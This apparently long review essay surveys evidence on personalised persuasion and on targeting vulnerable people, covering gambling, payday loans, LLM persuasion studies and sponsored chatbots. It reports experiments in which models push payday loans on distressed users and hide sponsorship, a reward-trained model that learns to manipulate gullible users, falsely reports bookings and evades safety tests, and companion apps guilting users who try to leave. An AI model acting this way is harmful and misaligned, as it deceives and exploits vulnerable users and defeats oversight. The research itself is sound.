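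The counts from the crossword campaign make this worry reasonable. Among people low in openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 and the opposite ad only 8,926. Among people high in openness, the two ads reached nearly equal numbers. Most of the gain in installs came from the low-openness group. Budgets or bids may also explain that group's uneven reach.

The researchers replied in the same journal that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Later work has favoured the critics on the general point. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated divergent delivery in a live test, and warns marketers that such tests do not support causal conclusions the way randomised experiments do. It still recommends using the tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform.

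That advice makes sense, because a retailer profits whether the wording persuaded people or the software found those most likely to buy. But this also means the objection is little reassurance for vulnerable users, who may be among the most likely buyers.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, avoided the problem by doing the randomising themselves. They had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For one group, it swapped the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads chosen for other people. For a control group, it replaced each ad with itself, so that any side effects of the software would be the same in both groups. The swap reduced clicks on ads by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much users differ from one another). In the long run, people who saw other people's ads also spent 13% less time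 on Facebook, which suggests that many users prefer relevant ads.

This is good evidence that choosing the offer increases clicks, but it does not show how much a seller gains by rewording the pitch.

### What 702 experiments found

Laboratory experiments on wording avoid the delivery problem because the experimenter decides who reads which message. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 of these experiments, with 206,482 participants. Each compared a message that fitted people's goals, values or personality with another message. The average correlation between getting the matched message and being persuaded was 0.20. If half of all participants were persuaded, this would mean that about 60% of those who got the matched message were persuaded, compared with 40% of the rest.

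The effect was smaller in the experiments closest to what an assistant's operator could do. It was 0.17 when the matched message was compared with a generic one, and 0.30 when it was compared with one that conflicted with people's motives. When researchers guessed a trait from a proxy instead of measuring it, the effect was 0.14. It was below 0.10 among patients and people at risk of an illness, but we can't conclude from this that ill people are harder to sell to, because many of those experiments probably concerned health, where matching has less effect than it does for consumer products.

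Results also varied widely between experiments. The likely range for a new study mostly ran from a correlation of −0.20 or lower to one above 0.50, so a seller who tailors a message may do much better than average or lose customers. Matching a message to the context worked better (0.22) than matching it to lasting differences between people (0.17), so it may be more useful to know what somebody wants right now than what kind of person they are.

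Misjudging a person can reduce persuasion more than judging them correctly increases it. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments in which, for example, appealing to conservative values reduced persuasion among liberals more than appealing to liberal values increased it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Messages personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of the studies.

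This matters for inferred vulnerabilities because many of the inferences are wrong. Suppose a general ad sells to 1.0% of viewers, and an ad written for depressed people sells to 1.2% of viewers who are depressed and 0.9% of the others. If only 30% of the people the system flags are depressed, the tailored ad sells to 0.99% of them, slightly less than the general ad would. If 80% are depressed, the tailored ad sells to 1.14% and is worth using.

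### Language models with and without personal data

A language model can write a new pitch for every person at almost no cost and revise it after every reply. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) generated ads from one-line instructions such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants compared ads written for opposite ends of a trait and rated which was more effective. In a sample of 471, more extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, with a standardised effect of 0.29. The effects for conscientiousness and openness were smaller, and there was none for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made no significant difference.

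Across their four studies, with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues concluded that personalised messages had more influence. But the iPhone test again compared opposites, and people may prefer an ad without buying the phone. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain when a model tailored political messages to people's demographic details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed that this did not settle the question and that better models or methods might find an effect.

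*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied live debates rather than single messages. 900 participants spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who had none of this data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. The odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the data and 15.7% lower for humans with it, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

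The 81.2% figure combines two changes, because it compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with the data (1.812) by its odds ratio without it (1.219) isolates the effect of the data and gives about 1.49, an increase in the odds of 49%. Many people have taken the full 81.2% for the effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as confirmation that personalisation is "a decisive factor".

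The original article reported that this increase was statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, with a P value of 0.07. The data may have had no effect on the odds or may have more than doubled them, and the experiment was too small to tell which.

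*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. For some conversations the researchers gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. For others they also used up to nine demographic and political facts to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and none of the methods added more than 1 point.

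Other changes increased persuasion much more than personalization did. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training (the further training after a model's initial training on text) were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

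The evidence for this general persuasive power became much stronger in 2026. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* had found too little evidence of any overall difference between models and people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against champion debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive. The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers when participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

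The AI achieved this mostly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. People were just as likely to be moved by false claims as by true ones. The effects faded, with an average shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring about political opinions but less so about sales, because someone persuaded to take out a loan still owes the money if they change their mind a month later.

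The evidence on political opinions now largely agrees that knowing basic facts about a person makes a good model only slightly more persuasive. If the same holds for sales, an operator that refuses to tailor its pitches gives up little revenue, but its users are still exposed to most of the persuasion.

It may not hold for sales, though. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) observes that most persuasion studies have models tailor their replies to opinions or demographics, whereas ChatGPT and Claude can use stored memories of a user's life. An advertiser who knows that a man's landlord called an hour ago can tell a good deal about which loan ad will move him, while knowing that he is 34 and left school at 18 is little help in choosing an argument on school uniforms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people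 and found that the model's influence differed between public policy, finance and health, so results from politics are an uncertain guide to loans or medicines.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of knowing a person's passing state. In the study, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these signals and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. Before they were told about the sensing, they also rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After they were told, the difference was 0.33 points, though they may have been tired by then, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

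Doubling the rate of persuasion is a far larger effect than any the political experiments found for personal data. But the sample was tiny, and the comparison conversations lacked both the signals and the instruction to adapt, so the instruction may account for part of the difference. The result fits the earlier finding that messages matched to context work better than messages matched to lasting traits. For now, it justifies a larger trial but is too weak to support much else.

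### Gambling, debt and low mood

None of these language-model experiments specifically recruited people in difficulty. Evidence about such people comes mostly from interviews, surveys and a few field trials, and it generally shows how marketing affects them, not how much more a seller gains by knowing about their difficulty.

The evidence is best for gambling. For *Exploring the Impact of Gambling Advertising* (2009), Per Binde interviewed 25 Swedes with past or current gambling problems. A quarter said that advertising had had no effect on their problems, just over half called the effect marginal, and a fifth described a tangible one. None thought it was the main cause. Advertising did trigger impulses to gamble and make it harder to keep to a decision to stop or cut down. That effect is the concern when someone who has quit gambling asks an assistant for weekend ideas.

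Interviews depend on people knowing what influenced them, but larger studies have reached similar conclusions. In 2023, Ellen McGrane and colleagues reviewed eight systematic reviews and concluded that gambling advertising increases gambling. They also concluded that more exposure is linked to more gambling, and that children and people already at risk are the most susceptible. Much of the underlying research is correlational, though. People who gamble heavily notice more gambling ads, and bookmakers send them more offers, so some of the association would exist even if the ads had no effect.

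A randomised trial that Matthew Rockloff, Philip Newall and colleagues published in 2025 avoids this difficulty. They recruited a little over 200 Australians who bet on sport or racing and asked half of them to opt out of bookmakers' emails, texts and app notifications. Over the next two weeks, the people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported fewer harms than the other group. The trial was short and relied on self-reports, but it shows that direct marketing can cause people to gamble more. The participants were regular bettors, and many of them may have had no problem with gambling.

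A bookmaker that aims its ads at profitable customers will end up targeting people with a gambling problem, whether or not it looks for them. According to the House of Lords committee report *Gambling Harm: Time for Action* (2020), the industry makes 60% of its profits from the 5% of customers who have a gambling problem or are at risk of developing one.

The most useful trial on expensive credit is *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues. They worked with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former customers and randomly varied the interest rate and the design of the letter. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman, or showing fewer examples of possible loans, increased demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. The researchers had struggled to predict which features would work, and concluded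 that the successful ones appealed to intuition more than to reason.

That trial shows that trivial changes to a pitch can affect decisions about costly loans, though none of its letters depended on an inference about the borrower's distress. Presentation can also protect people. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), by Bertrand and Adair Morse, tested this with payday loans, which are short, expensive advances on wages. Lenders showed some customers what the fees add up to in dollars over several months, and those customers borrowed about 11% less.

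It is less certain whether money worries weaken judgement. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues found that poorer shoppers in New Jersey did worse on reasoning tests after thinking about an expensive car repair, while richer shoppers did not. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 experiments from the wider research on scarcity, and some clearly succeeded while others clearly failed. Even with unimpaired judgement, a tenant behind on rent has good reason to find a quick loan attractive.

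Laboratory studies suggest that sadness changes what people will pay. In *Misery Is Not Miserly* (2008), Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed participants a sad or neutral film clip, then offered to sell them a water bottle. The sad group was willing to pay almost four times as much, although only about 30 people took part. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Jennifer Lerner and colleagues found that people they had made sad would accept 13% to 34% less money to avoid waiting three months for it. These results may not apply to people with depression, which is far more severe than the sadness caused by a film clip and often takes away the wish to buy anything.

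Marketers have thought about using mood. In 2013 the media agency PHD published a survey which found that American women felt least attractive on Monday mornings, and advised beauty brands to concentrate their advertising on "prime vulnerability moments". PHD gave no evidence that such timing increases sales.

The most notorious case is a 23-page document from 2017 that two of Facebook's Australian executives prepared for a large bank. *The Australian*, a national newspaper, reported on it on 1 May that year. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed "a confidence boost". The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers, some of them only 14.

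Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at the company, told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook did share signals about users' emotional states with advertisers, and that beauty companies could reach girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta disputes this account.

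The document is good evidence that staff at an advertising company thought the emotional states of teenagers would interest a bank. The public record on whether advertisers ever used those emotional states consists of a denial and an accusation. Neither side has published results from any campaign, so even if the accusation is true, nobody outside the company can say whether the ads worked.

### Why there are so few trials

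An ethics board would be right to refuse the obvious experiment, which would identify people in distress, show half of them an ad built around that distress, and count the purchases. Akbulut and colleagues studied low-stakes decisions because, they state, researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in human experiments. *Attention to advertising and memory for brands under alcohol intoxication* measured how drunk visitors to a student club already were, because the researchers thought it unethical to give them alcohol. The study therefore could not separate the effects of drink from other differences between people who drink more and people who drink less.

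Consent creates another difficulty. Someone who agrees to take part in a study of ads for anxious people will read those ads with suspicion, which will affect the results. Platforms run experiments without asking users, but they have little reason to publish them. Facebook faced public outrage in 2014 after Adam Kramer and colleagues reported that they had altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds, even though the change in what users went on to write was tiny. Research on antidepressant advertising avoided the consent problem by sending actors to doctors, but using actors would not show whether persuasion drives real users into debt.

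The lack of trials is therefore no evidence that the effect is small, nor does it justify quoting 50% or 81% as the gain from exploiting a vulnerability. We can be fairly confident that marketing leads regular bettors to gamble more, and that targeting helps sellers find people who will respond. There is some evidence, mostly from small studies, that a passing mood changes what people will pay or accept. Nobody has published a measurement of how much more an assistant could sell by noticing distress in a chat.

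An assistant's operator could measure the effect of showing loan ads to users it flags as short of money, without harming anyone, by withholding the ads from a random half of them. Rockloff and colleagues randomised the removal of marketing in the same way. If users agreed to share whether they later borrowed and defaulted, the comparison would show how many loans the ads had caused and how many of those ended in default. The operator would also learn how much it had been earning from those loans.

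## What assistants do when they are told or rewarded to sell

An operator can make an assistant sell by putting an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before every conversation and that users do not see. It can also train the model on a reward, such as purchases or thumbs-up ratings, so that behavior that earns the reward becomes more common. Researchers have tried both methods, and both have produced models that treat vulnerable people differently from everyone else.

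### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

The best evidence on how much sponsored recommendations influence people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive the one they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

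One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The other four talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. In one of these four groups, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
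|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people in the plain persuasion group noticed any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

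Instructing the assistant to persuade made a large difference, while moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The five models did not differ significantly. The assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it attached caveats to the unsponsored ones. Users chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of those caveats. Tailoring the pitch to the user was less strongly associated with a sponsored choice than criticizing the alternatives was, which agrees with the earlier evidence that personal data helps a good persuader only a little. The models decided when to use each tactic, though, so these associations may not be causal.

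Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points, and the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the label may still have had a modest benefit. Even so, more than half of the people who saw both a warning and a label chose a sponsored book.

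An older experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It tested 179 people on a chatbot that profiled users from their chats and included suitable products in its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no ads. Without a disclosure, people rated answers with ads as more credible and helpful than answers from an ad-free version. When they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several tried to ask about the ads or change their privacy settings by typing to the chatbot.

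After choosing a book, participants in the 2026 experiment could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the group where the assistant had only listed sponsored books first. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not a significant change.

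Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the assistant had created genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book stood by it. That seems too strong. About two-thirds of participants preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them cared little about what they had picked, and such choices are easy to redirect. An experiment with free books cannot show whether a tenant choosing a loan, who has more at stake, would resist harder or be too frightened to resist at all.

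### Recommending the expensive flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models without real customers. Each model acted as the assistant on a travel site and had to recommend one of two flights from New York to Mumbai with similar schedules. The system prompt included an instruction to prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

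The models also received clues about the traveller's income, though no prompt stated it or asked the models to consider it. One traveller might be a neurosurgeon who wanted to catch a concert, another a warehouse worker whose relative's care had fallen through. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to richer travellers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6%. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 62 percentage points. But the richer travellers mostly flew for pleasure and the poorer ones to deal with a problem, so part of the gap may be a response to the reason for the trip rather than to income.

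Three models leaned the other way, although GPT-5 Mini and GPT-3.5 did so by only a point or two. Qwen-2.5 7B recommended the expensive flight to poorer travellers 9 points more often than to richer ones. The reversals were clearer when the traveller had already asked to book the cheaper flight and the model could simply have booked it. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick brought up the sponsored alternative with 53% of poorer travellers and 31% of richer ones, and Qwen-3 Next did so with 55% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite, at 66% and 93%. The same instruction therefore led some models to promote the sponsored flight more often to poorer travellers and another to promote it more often to richer ones, and an operator would have to test its model to find out which it does. Across all models, about 65% of the replies that raised the sponsored flight did not make clear that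 it was sponsored.

### A model of the trade-off

Wu and colleagues also wanted to know how much each assistant responded to the user's interests and how much to the company's. They repeated the flight test with the traveller's wealth stated, from $400 to $200,000, and with a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets. They then described each party's benefit, or utility, with a formula. For the user it is

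*U*(user) = *V* − *c*/*w*,

where *V* is the value of the trip, *c* the price of the ticket and *w* the user's wealth. The same ticket hurts more when it takes a larger share of what the person has. For the company it is

*U*(company) = *B* + *rc*,

where *B* is the ordinary profit on a sale and *r* the commission rate, which is zero for the unsponsored flight.

The researchers assume that the assistant's choice depends on a weighted sum of the two, β*U*(user) + γ*U*(company). Both flights get the traveller to Mumbai at about the same time, so *V* is the same for each and cancels out when the assistant compares them. *B* cancels in the same way. The probability of recommending the sponsored flight is then

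*P* = σ[α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ],

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term, α, is the assistant's readiness to recommend the sponsored flight before it takes either party's money into account. The second term is negative, because the sponsored flight costs more, and it grows as the user's wealth shrinks. An assistant with a large β therefore spares poorer users. One with a large γ sells harder when the commission is higher.

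If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 and 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. To compare this burden on the user with dollars of commission, the researchers divided each by its standard deviation. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, it had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. An increase of one standard deviation in the burden therefore multiplied the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 0.44 (e to the power −0.81), while the same increase in commission multiplied them by about 1.42. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, so the burden strongly affected its recommendations and the commission had almost no effect.

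Most models, like these two, gave more weight to the user's means, but many also had such a high α that the user's circumstances could have little effect. Converted to a probability, α was 93% for GPT-5 Mini and practically 100% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the traveller had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

### Payday loans for people in trouble

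Another of Wu and colleagues' tests resembles the case of the tenant behind on rent. The system prompt named two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, and asked the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The user then wrote that their rent was due in a few days and they were a few hundred dollars short, that they could not afford insulin for a younger brother, or that they had just gambled away their life savings.

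Nine of the ten models in the published results promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so in 71% of conversations, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in 0% or 1%. These users had disclosed their trouble, so the models did not have to infer it. Every model could also have declined without disobeying the instruction, since a loan of this kind is rarely necessary for the borrower's benefit.

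In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with freely available weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. By their count, the OpenAI models promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. GPT-4o promoted other sponsors less often. When users asked for help with a maths problem, it promoted a sponsored study service in only 4 of 100 trials.

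Those counts come from software that searched each reply for the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan" and scored any match as a promotion. A reply that warned the user against payday loans would therefore count as promoting them. Maier and colleagues read 30 random replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, because even if the software had scored all 30 correctly, the true error rate could be close to 10%. The models probably did promote the lenders most of the time, but the 100% figure may be too high.

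The flight results also depended on the scoring method. When three language models scored the same 1,000 replies, the share of sponsored recommendations came out at 47%, 65% and 71%. Maier and colleagues report that their α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly matches Wu's 0.86, but theirs is in log-odds and Wu's is a probability. Converted to a probability, theirs is about 69%, compared with Wu's 86%. The pattern by income was more consistent. All ten of the open models recommended the expensive flight more often to richer travellers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the traveller's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by almost 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few points.

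Maier and colleagues also tested a defence for users by adding a sentence to the traveller's message that asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably accounts for most of the drop, although the article's title credits the table. A different request, which had no table and asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, reduced the rate on the open models to 2.4%.

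Instructions from the operator were less dependable. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction often raised the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini above 90%, and nobody has explained why.

The traveller's defence works for someone who suspects the assistant and knows what they want from a flight. Maier and colleagues did not try it in the payday test, and they doubt it would help there, because a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around. Their doubt seems right for the tenant, who asks how to get through the month and has no list of products to compare.

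In all these tests, the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction. OpenAI selects ChatGPT's ads with separate software and says the ads do not influence answers, so the results do not describe ChatGPT as it runs today. The results apply better to the many businesses that put a chatbot on their own website, since those businesses write their own system prompts.

### Newer models with a hidden goal

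Most of the models in those experiments now have successors. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues published results for 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in the experiment with matched customer messages described earlier. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no sales goal, and kept only the cases where it clearly recommended one. They then used the system prompt to tell the model to get the customer to take the other option, so whenever the instruction worked, the model went against its own advice.

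In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With the hidden goal, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

To measure this kind of targeting, Jiang and colleagues counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a lever, meaning a reason or pressure to accept the operator's option. They then compared how much the goal increased that share for vulnerable customers and for matched customers who said the opposite:

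τ = (*e*[goal, vulnerable] − *e*[no goal, vulnerable]) − (*e*[goal, control] − *e*[no goal, control]),

where each *e* is the share of replies that exploit the situation. If the goal raised the share from 5% to 25% among customers short of money, and from 5% to 15% among customers with plenty, τ would be 10 points. The subtraction removes any extra pushiness that the goal produces with everybody.

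Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, τ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. It rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the prompt offered points for success and told the model to think about what the customer wants and fears. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the sample, reached 19.4 and 21.6 points without any such incentive. The models tended to offer emotional relief to anxious customers and to present a cost as a saving to customers short of money. When customers had nobody to talk to, the models tended to offer themselves as someone to rely on.

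The two experiments set different tasks, so this result need not contradict the finding that most models spare poorer travellers. Poverty is a reason not to buy an expensive flight, but many of Jiang and colleagues' goals were to get the customer to skip a protective step, and a model can use a lack of money to argue for skipping it. Money trouble raised exploitation by 12.7 points for those goals. A model might well steer a poor traveller away from an expensive ticket and then talk them out of buying insurance.

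The OpenAI models changed most between generations. GPT-4.1-mini behaved like the open models. GPT-5.4-mini still pushed the goal in 31.3% of replies, but the goal increased its use of money as a means of persuasion less for customers who were short of money than for others. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under every instruction. Developers can evidently build models that refuse to do this, but the Gemini result means that buyers cannot assume a new model will refuse. The sample contained no Claude models. The customers were invented and each sent a single message, and nobody measured whether real people would have followed the advice.

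An outsider can often recognise the exploitation. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on assistants' replies that distinguished exploitative pushes from ordinary salesmanship 79% of the time, using the reply alone. Proving who is responsible is much harder. When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on examples of openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from the operator or from the model's own tendencies. Training on examples of hidden goals improved them considerably.

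### Targeting that nobody ordered

Assistants can also fail vulnerable people when no sponsor is involved. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes how models reply to distressed users who ask for luxury goods as status symbols. Some models agreed that the world is unkind to people without status, gently discouraged the purchase, and then helped with it in detail. These models failed to protect users, but they had no sales target to meet. Training on a reward can go further and produce a model that looks for vulnerable users.

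*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens. Its procedure imitates a company that improves its chatbot with users' ratings.

1. A model that has already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks with simulated users about their problems. Some of these users feel drawn to drugs, theft or violence.
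2. Another language model, playing the user, gives each reply a thumbs up or down. In the most important version, 98% of users judge replies sensibly. The other 2% have backgrounds which suggest that they are gullible or lean too heavily on the chatbot, and they reward it for encouraging what they already want to do.
3. Training makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely.
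4. The updated model talks with users again and the cycle repeats. Its replies vary at random, so some are slightly more encouraging than others. When those please a gullible user, the next version encourages such users a little more.

If 20 of 1,000 users are gullible, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 980, and one that encourages everyone pleases 20. A model can please all 1,000 by encouraging the gullible users and giving the rest sound advice. This requires telling the two groups apart, so training strengthens the model's response to any cue in the text that separates them, even if nobody asked for a way to detect gullibility. The researchers' model learned to behave this way, and it still did when the backgrounds no longer stated outright that a user was gullible.

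The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a ticket-booking task, for example, the model trained without this filter learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, while the model trained with it learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual in the model trained with 2% gullible users, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful behavior.

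The users in this experiment were simulated, with preferences written by the researchers, and the models were small even for 2024. The experiment shows that a reward can produce targeting, but not that any company's training has done so. A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. OpenAI did not report whether the effect was worse for vulnerable users.

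A seller would use purchases as the reward instead of ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pitches for real Amazon products, then trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. With one training method, Llama-3.1-8B's pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56% of the time, and real people preferred them at almost the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou describe this as a 14% increase, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen3-8B gained almost no sales from training, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%.

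These are small effects on honesty, and El and Zou did not examine whether the trained models treated some customers worse than others. No public experiment seems to combine the two designs by rewarding purchases and including a few customers in financial distress. The mechanism Williams and colleagues describe gives good reason to expect that a model trained this way would target the distressed customers, provided they buy more readily and their messages reveal their distress. A company could not prevent this just by forbidding its staff to write predatory instructions, because the model could learn to target customers without them.

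### Companion apps and the goodbye

Some operators earn more the longer a user stays. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, and make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, ads. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Users often say goodbye before leaving. Across three sets of real conversations, they did so in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

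For the main test, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with a character and then saying goodbye. Two coders read the replies and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
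| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Characters also claimed they would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye, or acted out physically restraining the user. We cannot tell from the audit how these replies arose. A company may have written them into its instructions, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the models may be imitating clingy characters in fiction. The behaviour is avoidable, since Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies in 200 goodbyes.

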